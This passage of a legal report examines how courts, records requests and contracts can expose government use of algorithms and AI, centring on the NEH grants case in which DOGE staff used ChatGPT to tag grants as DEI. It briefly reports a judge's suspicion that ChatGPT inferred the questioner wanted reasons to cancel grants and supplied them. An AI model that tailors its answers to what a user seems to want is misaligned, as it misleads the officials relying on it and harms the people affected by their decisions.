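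In the best-known European case, the campaigners knew the program's name from the start. Spanish electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people on low incomes and some other groups. Civio, a Spanish organisation that campaigns for open government, had built an online tool to help people apply. Civio found that BOSCO was rejecting some applicants who qualified, including some people on widow's pensions. In 2018 it asked the government for the program's technical specification, test results and source code.

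Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law. Civio sued and lost twice. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

The court reasoned that the right of access to public information matters more when the state automates decisions about people's entitlements, because citizens need a way to check how the program applies the law. The government's copyright in the program did not automatically outweigh that right. The court also rejected the security argument, since outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses that need fixing. The ruling now guides Spain's lower courts, and other people requesting information can rely on it.

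It is less clear how far the ruling extends to other systems. The judges weighed the interests in this case, and the facts of BOSCO favoured Civio because the state owned the program and the program only applied conditions that were already public. A court could reasonably decide differently about a system that a private company owns, or about a model that predicts fraud, where publishing the code might help people evade detection. Source code would also reveal less about a machine-learning system, because much of its behaviour comes from its training data.

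BOSCO also shows why information requests can't replace public lists. Civio could ask for the code because it knew the program existed and had evidence of its mistakes. Civio then waited seven years, while BOSCO went on deciding applications. A US version of BOSCO might never appear in an AI inventory, because it follows rules that people wrote.

### An official with a chatbot

Suppose an official in a benefits office pastes a claimant's letter into a general chatbot, using an ordinary account that his department provides, and asks whether her reason for missing a deadline is good enough. The chatbot answers that it is not. The official agrees, asks it to draft a refusal, and signs. Many officials could do this today. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, told a conference that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees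 access to a major chatbot.

The public inventory would probably show very little. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports, so one entry can cover every office in a department. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, lists "consolidated" uses separately from individual ones. A reader can learn from those entries that staff somewhere use AI for drafting, but not whether it influenced a particular refusal.

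The department is supposed to report this use separately if the chatbot's answer was the main basis for the refusal, because OMB presumes that AI that decides benefit claims is high-impact. But someone would first have to discover that an official was using a drafting tool to judge claims, and the official would probably say, sincerely, that he had made the decision himself.

The claimant would receive no notice under US rules, and she might receive none in the EU. The EU's privacy regulation covers solely automated decisions, and here an official read the chatbot's answer and agreed with it, although a court might examine this more closely if he always agreed. The AI Act's duty to give notice applies to high-risk systems, and the chatbot's supplier did not design it for benefit claims. A department that adopted it for that purpose could take on a supplier's legal responsibilities, but it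 is much less clear what happens when one official uses it that way on his own initiative.

An information request is the most likely way to uncover the exchange. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* obtained records of how Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT in his job. He had asked it, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. The request succeeded partly because Kyle had already said in an interview that he used the chatbot. Our claimant has no such tip, so she would have to guess that a chatbot was involved, request the official's exchanges from around the right date, and hope that the department had kept them.

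If the official used a personal account, the department might hold no copy. US law requires federal employees who conduct government business on private accounts to forward the messages to an official account within 20 days. But the statute defines such messages as communications between individuals, so it may not cover exchanges with a chatbot.

Sometimes AI use is discovered by accident. In May 2025 a White House commission published a report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies, and reporters noticed that some of its web links contained a tag typical of ChatGPT. A short refusal letter has no footnotes that could reveal AI use. An official's exchange with a chatbot might be discovered only if the claimant sued for some other reason and the judge let her look beyond the official file, as happened in the humanities grants case.

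## Discovery against the government: the humanities grants case

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, the agency itself compiles the administrative record that the judge will read. An official collects the documents, certifies that they are complete and files them. That official may not know that a colleague consulted a chatbot, so the prompt and the answer can be left out without anyone hiding them. Judges presume the certificate is accurate unless the plaintiff gives them reason to doubt it, but the best evidence of a gap is usually in the missing documents.

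### When a court will look beyond the record

The APA requires judges to review "the whole record". Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the humanities grants case, took this to mean everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly" in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). By that definition, a chatbot's answer belongs in the record if an official relied on it. A plaintiff who can show that the agency considered something and left it out of the record can ask the judge to have it added.

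That gets her documents but no testimony. To question officials under oath, she usually needs what the Supreme Court in 1971 called a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Plaintiffs made that showing in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had said that the 2020 census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to protect minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called his explanation contrived. It held that the trial judge had ordered discovery too early, but that the documents ultimately justified it. It had earlier stopped the plaintiffs from questioning Ross himself, though.

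A plaintiff can claim that officials violated the Constitution as well as the APA. Free-speech claims often depend on why an official acted, which the official file may not reveal. Some judges allow ordinary discovery on constitutional claims, while others worry that any plaintiff could then escape the record rule by adding one.

### What the deliberative process privilege covers

Even if a judge allows discovery, the government can still withhold documents under the deliberative process privilege. It protects the advice, recommendations and internal discussion that lead up to a decision, on the theory that staff will argue less frankly if they expect a court to read their emails. It doesn't cover the final decision or the routine work of carrying it out. The privilege is also qualified, so a judge can order disclosure if the plaintiff's need is great enough.

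It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot. When an official asks a model whether to refuse a claim, the official has not yet decided, and the prompt may reveal much about the official's thinking. But the model's answer won't become less frank because a judge might read it. The government's case for secrecy therefore looks stronger for the prompt than for the answer.

In some courts the issue may never come up, because a plaintiff could lose her case without learning that the official had asked a chatbot anything. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agencies, held that deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record. Unless the plaintiff shows bad faith, the agency doesn't have to list the ones it left out.

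### How DOGE chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a small federal agency that funds books, archives, museum projects and research. Under the process Congress set out, outside experts review each grant application, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. The agency rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he recalled involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

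In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 touched on these subjects, from "high" to "not applicable". On 12 March two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

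Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that later sued, counts 1,162 of them in its *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he later testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

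One of the grants was for a history of how plastics companies persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered yes because the industry had influenced city officials, and added the tag "#DEI". Another project aimed to use special imaging to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. ChatGPT counted it as DEI because it would shed light on Jewish thought two thousand years ago. Because the answers were so poor, McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This suspicion was not based on a test. The words "at all" in the question probably explain many of the errors, since almost any work on history or culture has some connection to a group of people.

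Fox combined the answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. A column headed "DEI Rationale" reproduced ChatGPT's explanations word for word. He sent the spreadsheet to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him that a chatbot had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

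ChatGPT's answers affected the result less than this suggests. By the plaintiffs' count, neither the staff nor ChatGPT had labeled about 400 grants from the Biden years as DEI. DOGE presumed that these were wasteful too, and only about 40 grants from those years survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT seldom saved a grant. The main effect of a "yes" was to give DOGE a written reason, and it also meant that McDonald could not get the grant off the list.

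Between 1 and 3 April DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Fox sent the termination letters from an account outside the agency's email system, with McDonald's typed signature. The letters told grantees that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

### How the evidence came out

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued on 1 May 2025 with two other scholarly associations, one for historians and one for scholars of language and literature. The Authors Guild and seven grantees sued on 12 May, and McMahon joined the two cases. In July she granted a preliminary injunction covering individual grantees, finding that they would probably win their free speech claim. At that point she knew nothing about ChatGPT's role and little about DOGE's. She also found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they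 were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

In *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH), the government argued that the judge should look only at the administrative record. In September she wrote on one of the filings that this was "NOT correct", because the case was mainly about free speech and discovery was therefore "entirely appropriate". Her note appears in the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 25 September she allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and answers. Four days later the government filed a certified record for the termination of more than 1,400 grants. It contained 27 documents, all from the NEH, and none explained how the grants were chosen.

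A government shutdown then paused the case for weeks. The government did not respond to the plaintiffs' requests until 2 December, and the plaintiffs complained that it still refused to search DOGE's files. On 18 December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, relying partly on McDonald's sworn statements describing DOGE's part in choosing the grants. Four days later she ordered the government to hand over the documents by 16 January 2026 and to produce four officials for questioning by 30 January, and said she would grant no extensions.

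The government produced about 3,700 documents, and Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald testified under oath between 23 and 30 January. The use of ChatGPT came out in the case only then, nearly ten months after the letters. Both the documents and the testimony mattered. Cavanaugh testified that the final decision on cuts belonged to agency heads (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*). But McDonald had told DOGE by email that the decision was theirs, and Cavanaugh admitted that he and Fox had overruled McDonald. He also admitted that there had been no pressure from the White House, although Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top".

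The government withheld or redacted other documents, and after negotiations the two sides still disagreed about 96 of them. McMahon read the disputed material privately where she needed to and rejected every claim of privilege in her *Opinion and Order* of February 2026. Most of the claims concerned legal advice, yet 36 of the documents had no lawyer on them, and the government argued that officials at several agencies had shared a legal interest in ending the grants lawfully. She answered that this theory would make nearly all coordination between agencies secret. Other emails included lawyers, but they worked for DOGE, and no law authorised them to represent the NEH. One of them had asked whether the NEH's general counsel had seen a draft press release.

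The government claimed the deliberative process privilege over the remaining 16 documents. Some dealt only with paperwork after the decision, so the privilege didn't cover them. McMahon also held that the government cannot use the privilege to hide its reasons when the lawsuit is about whether those reasons were lawful. The second holding helps plaintiffs far more, because a prompt written to select grants for termination comes before the decision, and an agency would want to call it deliberative.

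Some evidence may be permanently lost. McDonald testified that he had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete themselves within days. Cavanaugh used the same app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" of cancelled grants. The plaintiffs asked the judge to punish the government for failing to keep these messages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The ChatGPT exchanges survived because Fox kept them in a spreadsheet.

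In March 2026 the plaintiffs put videos of the four depositions on YouTube, and ACLS published the transcripts and emails. The government asked for a protective order to restrict what the plaintiffs could show the public. McMahon made them take the videos down while she considered the request. On 23 March she refused it, because the videos showed public officials discussing their official work and the government had not identified a specific, serious harm.

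### The judgment and the money

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints the administration disliked. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, she held, because DOGE had treated what she called "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" as a reason to cancel a grant (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, 2026).

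The government had argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. The judge rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project", as PBS reported in *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. An agency that picks a tool and acts on its output is therefore responsible for the result, even if nobody there knows how the tool reached it. This reasoning doesn't forbid agencies from using AI to review grants. The test would have been just as unlawful if Fox had applied it by hand.

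Discovery mattered most on the question of authority. Congress gave the power over these grants to the NEH's chair, and DOGE had none. The government insisted that McDonald had made the decision, and his name was on every letter. With only the 27 documents, the judge would have had much less reason to doubt that. The emails and depositions showed that DOGE chose the grants, overruled McDonald and sent the letters, so the authority claim, which had looked weak in July 2025, succeeded.

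McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters, tell the grantees about her ruling and not redirect the money because of the terminations, but she did not order it to pay anyone. Claims for money under a government contract generally belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, and she accepted that grantees might need to sue there to get their money. Supreme Court precedent complicates this, because that court cannot hear a suit while another based on largely the same facts is pending elsewhere. Similarly, in August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze of grants from the Biden years but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

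The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the appeal was still open in late August. On 5 August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be set aside in case the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had asked for 15%, win fees from it. She kept the share small because the rest could go to the work the NEH had approved, so she evidently expects grantees to be paid.

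### The Supreme Court's order on DOGE

Another group got much less information from DOGE. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), which investigates government ethics, had asked for DOGE's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers agencies, and the government argued that DOGE was not an agency because it only advised the president. DOGE's status depends largely on whether it has substantial authority of its own. To find out, a federal judge in Washington allowed CREW to obtain documents and written answers and to question Amy Gleason, DOGE's acting administrator.

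On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the judge's discovery order was too broad and sent the case back for it to be narrowed. CREW could not demand the content of DOGE's recommendations or find out whether agencies had followed them, because an entity's status as an agency "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade". The Court added that the separation of powers calls for "judicial deference and restraint" when judges order discovery into communications inside the executive branch. Three justices would have left the order in place. Discovery could continue, but without the part that would have revealed most about how DOGE worked.

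The two cases can be reconciled, because CREW wanted the recommendations as indirect evidence of what kind of body DOGE was, while the NEH plaintiffs claimed that the recommendations were the decision and that the reasons behind them were unconstitutional. The NEH plaintiffs could hardly prove their case without the recommendations. But the Supreme Court's warning about restraint isn't limited to freedom of information cases, and McMahon did not discuss it in her February ruling. The government could raise it in the Second Circuit. A win there might make other judges more cautious, though it could not make the depositions secret again.

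The Supreme Court's reasoning also creates a problem of proof. Under that reasoning, DOGE's influence would not have counted as authority if it had only persuaded McDonald. The plaintiffs could show that it had done more because they saw what DOGE recommended, how he objected and what happened next. CREW could not ask for that kind of evidence. Anyone trying to prove that an advisory body, or an AI system that officially only makes recommendations, is really making the decisions may face the same obstacle.

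### Whether other plaintiffs could do the same

The plaintiffs got the files mainly because of their constitutional claim. It gave McMahon a reason to allow discovery beyond the record, and it defeated the deliberative process privilege because the government's motives were the issue. Most people harmed by an official decision have no such claim. If a program misreads a payslip, the claimant loses money through a mistake, and motive is irrelevant.

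Congress has ruled out discovery for some of the largest groups of agency decisions. By statute, a court reviewing a denial of Social Security disability benefits can consider only the record of the agency's own proceedings. If important new evidence turns up, the judge can send the case back to the agency, but the claimant can't question officials. Appeals courts reviewing deportation orders must also decide on the administrative record alone. Agencies decide huge numbers of these cases, so the cases are an obvious target for automation.

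DOGE's position as an outsider also helped the plaintiffs. The NEH's record looked incomplete because everyone knew that people from another body had taken part. If the NEH's own staff had run the same prompt, the judge would have had less reason to doubt that the 27 documents were the complete record. The government would have had a much stronger claim to privilege over emails with the NEH's general counsel than over emails with DOGE's lawyers. The tool was also simple enough that anyone could read the question Fox had asked and see what was wrong with it, and no supplier intervened to protect a trade secret.

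These plaintiffs were also unusually well placed to sue. They included national organisations with lawyers, and more than 1,400 grantees had received nearly identical letters within three days. Their judge was willing to push. When documents were late again in February, she wrote, "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes", and ordered the government to deliver them by Monday, even if that was a public holiday. Individual judges largely decide how far to take discovery, and another might have accepted the government's certificate.

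Some of these circumstances are common. Any mass cancellation produces many potential plaintiffs, and officials who use AI to screen for political content will often invite a free-speech claim. The agencies that now use software to check grants against the president's orders could face a similar lawsuit, but they can also learn from this one. An agency that kept the screening in-house, copied its own lawyers into the discussion and wrote a plausible reason for each refusal would be much harder to expose, even if it asked the chatbot the same question.

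## Systems protected by trade secrets or national security

Once the judge allowed discovery in the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs could read the question DOGE had put to ChatGPT, because nobody claimed to own it. But agencies often buy systems from companies that treat the workings as a trade secret, meaning valuable business information kept from competitors. Military and intelligence agencies may classify theirs. These claims differ from the deliberative process privilege, which protects discussion among officials. A judge can order disclosure of a trade secret, which usually belongs to someone outside government, on terms that still keep it from competitors. But if a judge accepts the government's claim that evidence is a state secret, the other side will not see it, no matter how badly they need it.

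### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho uses Medicaid, the public health scheme for people on low incomes, to pay for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in institutions. In 2011 the state cut many of these adults' budgets. It called the formula behind the cuts a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs. The claim was odd because a health department has no competitors. The plaintiffs argued that federal law required the state to make its budgeting method public, Courthouse News reported. A federal judge stopped the cuts and ordered the state to disclose the formula, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

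The secret system was a spreadsheet. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and the software adjusted a starting sum. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her type of living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a final budget. The arithmetic was simple, but a family could not challenge any of these steps without knowing that they existed.

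In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found serious faults in the formula. Officials had used only 733 of 3,512 past records because the rest had errors or gaps. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. State staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked the actual number. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the state had since abolished that step. Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

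A June 2016 judgment in *K.W. v. Armstrong* then gave anyone, including people outside the programme, the right to inspect and copy the formula, software, data and assessors' training manuals. By then the case had run for more than four years, and Winmill had ordered Idaho to pay about $400,000 of the plaintiffs' legal fees. The injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

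The judgment did not cover the booklet that assessors used to score each person's abilities. The publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt owned its copyright. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet the state let people view the questions and answers without letting them make copies, and it barred the booklet from appeal hearings. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare their answers. Winmill had already ruled in March that the ban was unconstitutional because people can't prove an error in a document they can't bring to the hearing. He suggested disclosing only the relevant pages under a protective order. Under a settlement approved in 2017, people could get their completed booklets after signing a form that warned them about copyright.

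### Scores that only the supplier understands

From 2011 Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS owned the scoring system and calculated the scores. It refused to show its code to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas to stop the district from using these scores to end teachers' contracts.

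The union's expert, who had much better access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, saying it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis and that changing one teacher's data might alter everyone else's score.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test and could not retest the samples. But he did not think the teachers could force SAS to reveal its code. If a public agency makes important decisions with secret algorithms that deny people a fair hearing, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not check.

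Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too crude to be a rational way to judge teachers. He held that governments may use "blunt tools", so the teachers could object that they had no way to check the arithmetic, but not that the method was poor. If SAS had published everything, the district could probably have kept using the scores.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had been more accepting of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw a report with his risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed each factor. The court denied Loomis a new sentencing hearing, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that the score had not determined the sentence,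 and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. It required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had questioned whether such scores treat minority defendants fairly.

A warning may make a judge more cautious, but it gives the defendant nothing to test. Judges also can't easily tell how much a score influenced them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her own court did not understand COMPAS. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief, and at the hearing neither side's lawyers could say much about how the program worked.

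The two courts disagreed more about how far officials had relied on the score than about trade secrets. Houston, like Wisconsin, argued that its score was only one factor. Smith did not believe it, because the school board had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers rated ineffective by their scores. Without evidence of that goal, the district might have won with that argument, as Wisconsin did.

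### How a protective order works

Criminal defendants have a stronger position, because prosecutors choose their evidence and can leave it out if the supplier won't cooperate. In 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. The DNA on the gun was too limited for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much better a sample fits a suspect than an unrelated person. It linked Pickett to both items.

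New Jersey judges must decide whether a new scientific method is reliable before a jury hears about it. For the hearing on TrueAllele's reliability, Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code, test records and bug reports. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, answered that published validation studies were enough. He said the code had about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

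The trial judge refused the request, but the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division reversed him in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), holding that a defendant who shows a specific need may examine such code under a protective order. A court considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how far an order can protect the company; and anything else particular to the case. The judges were unimpressed by the validation studies. Journals had published seven of the 36, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had turned down requests to review the code, but they had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and one another's rulings.

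The court also pointed to errors that reviewers had found in other programs after courts ordered access. Its strongest example was New Jersey's breathalyser, whose code the state's Supreme Court had opened years earlier. It also cited STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele. The STRmix makers' rebuttal, *STRmix* (2021), said that some of what the court had heard about their product was wrong. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider for similar reasons, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The dispute weakens the STRmix example, but not the point that nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked TrueAllele's code. Later the same month, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered the code's disclosure, though Cybergenetics had said it was unwilling to disclose it.

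A protective order names the people who may see the material, limits what they may do with it and says how they must store it. Anyone who breaks it can face contempt of court. Its usefulness depends on its terms. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert read the code under supervision, with only pen and paper and without running the program. A breach would automatically cost $1 million. Pickett's lawyers proposed a stand-alone computer, with screenshots and testing software allowed, and a ban on any expert with a stake in a competitor. The appeals court called their terms reasonable and left the details to the trial judge. It noted that the federal court in northern California, which hears many of the largest patent disputes, has a model order with no financial penalty.

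If companies can show code to a rival's experts in a patent case, a murder defendant's expert should arguably get at least as much access. Even with a protective order, the defendant needs money for an expert, and much of what the expert finds may stay under seal, so the next defendant has to start again.

### What source code reveals about a trained model

A reviewer could find the entry in Idaho's spreadsheet that took $3,190.68 off K.C.'s budget, but a system that learned its behaviour from data has no such entry. The source code of a large language model mostly describes how to combine an input with billions of numbers, called weights, that training produced. Two models can run identical code and still decide the same claim differently because their weights differ. The weights are also hard to interpret, and researchers cannot yet fully explain how they produce an answer.

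Code can still reveal that an agency's software cut off long letters before they reached the model, or turned the model's "maybe" into a refusal. But a plaintiff also needs the exact model and the agency's instructions to it to rerun a claim with changed details.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey's appeals court considered a request for more than a program's code. After a shop robbery, New York police ran an image from the security video through facial recognition software for New Jersey investigators. The search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for the program's name, an explanation of how it worked, its error rates, any edits to the image and the other faces the search had returned. The court ordered prosecutors to provide this information because a defendant is entitled to evidence that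 could help him, and nobody could judge its value without seeing it. The list of other faces might have been the most useful item, since it could point to another suspect and could not be found by reading the code.

Courts can also get evidence about language models from the companies that run them. In late 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed and under a protective order, to news organisations suing it over copyright. Both sides were private parties, but a judge could use the same tools when the government is the defendant.

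If an agency runs a model whose weights are public, it could give the plaintiff an exact copy. When the model runs on a supplier's computers, the agency does not have the weights, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version before the case begins. The weights of a leading commercial model are so valuable that few judges would send them to an outside expert. A judge could more easily order the supplier to keep the old version available and let the expert submit test cases to it.

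### AI inside classified programmes

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is a model that its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around the programme that uses it. Rozenshtein concludes from this that courts and Congress cannot oversee such systems, because they can't see them and wouldn't understand them if they could. His claim that they wouldn't understand the systems is better supported than his claim that they can't see them.

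In a lawsuit, the government usually protects national security secrets by invoking the state secrets privilege. The head of a department must personally consider the material and formally claim that disclosing it would endanger national security. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that harm, and may read the material in private but does not always have to. If the claim succeeds, the case sometimes goes on without the evidence. The judge may dismiss the case if its subject is itself secret or if the defendant cannot answer without revealing secrets.

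The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows why critics distrust the state secrets privilege. Three civilians had died when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and their widows sued. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to produce the accident report, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and said very little about the equipment. In 2005 an appeals court still refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the report could have revealed something about the aircraft.

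People who suspect that a secret system has harmed them may have their cases dismissed because they cannot prove it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. A traveller whom a classified model picks out for extra searches would probably have the same difficulty.

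When the government brings a criminal case, secrecy can weaken its own position, whereas in a civil suit secrecy usually hurts the person who sued. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary. If the summary would be unfair to the defendant and the government still won't disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Secrecy would also have hurt New Jersey's prosecutors if Cybergenetics had refused to disclose its code.

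Some overseers can get access to secret information. Federal judges don't need a security clearance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve secret surveillance, has been able to call on cleared outside lawyers and technical experts since 2015. The president must by law keep the two intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed", but can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members. Auditors sometimes get access too. GAO staff reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Pentagon and picked four to examine closely for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

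Overseers with access to secrets can still be misinformed about them. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that for more than two years the National Security Agency had been checking phone records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the court's standard. The Justice Department reported the problem itself, and the agency explained that nobody there had fully understood the whole system. That software was far simpler than a modern AI model. Judges in a secret court also hear mainly from the government, so there may be nobody present with a reason to doubt what officials say.

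Congressional committees also depend on agencies for access to secret records. Senate staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records, far more than any plaintiff has obtained, for their study of how the agency had interrogated prisoners. During that work, CIA employees improperly searched the computers the staff were using, as the agency's inspector general found in 2014.

### Whether secrecy is a choice made at purchase

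Smith's reasoning in Houston suggests that an agency can't blame its supplier for secrecy, because the agency chose to buy a system that nobody could check. This is legally persuasive, since the constitutional duty falls on the agency and it can always stop using the product. But the reasoning gives officials too much credit for planning when they buy AI.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. In one, a company supplying maintenance software added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract, then found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. FEMA also failed to obtain certain data rights for a tool that assesses storm damage from aerial images, so it could not share the results with state officials. Early contracts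 for Maven, the military's system for finding possible targets in images, lacked the requirements that officials needed to hold suppliers to account. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but officials at every agency GAO spoke to said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

OMB addressed some of this in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. It directs agencies to settle who owns data and intellectual property, avoid depending on one supplier, and tell suppliers in advance what documentation a high-impact system will need. It also says they should test products before buying, using data the supplier hasn't seen. The 13 purchases GAO reviewed began before the memorandum, so their faults don't show that it has failed. But the terms GAO lists from it mainly protect the agency as a customer, and none gives a court, an auditor or a rejected claimant a right to see anything.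 The memorandum also exempts AI in national security systems.

An agency could require the supplier by contract to keep logs and old versions for as long as someone can sue, give notice before changing the model, allow independent tests, and provide a witness who can explain the system. The supplier could also agree in advance to disclose its code and test results under a protective order. Some suppliers would charge more or refuse to bid, but these terms would still cost much less than four years of litigation over a spreadsheet.

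Idaho later had a supplier that would not agree to disclosure. Its contractor, Liberty Healthcare, replaced the old booklet with an assessment owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The plaintiffs wanted people whose budgets fell to be able to consult the manual that assessors use to score them. The association refused "under any circumstances", although its website offered the manual for sale, and in April 2023 it gave notice that it would not renew its contract with Liberty. In an August 2023 ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale declined to let the state withhold the manual. She suggested that the parties could instead provide independent assessors who had access to it. The ruling protected the people in the programme but could not make the association renew its contract. A small state has little power over the owner of a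 specialised test, and the federal government may have little more over a leading AI company if it needs that company's model.

A contract also can't make a model's outputs explainable, and it doesn't help if the agency prefers secrecy and never asks for access. For classified systems, a contract can require the supplier to give access to cleared judges, auditors and committee staff, which stops the supplier from adding a trade secret claim to the government's own secrecy. It cannot waive the state secrets privilege, which belongs to the government and can make the contract hard to enforce. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, blamed the two companies building it and demanded $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. Courts could not examine that defence without exposing secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme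 Court left the Navy without its refund and the companies without the further payment they had claimed.

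## What a judge reviews when AI took part in a decision

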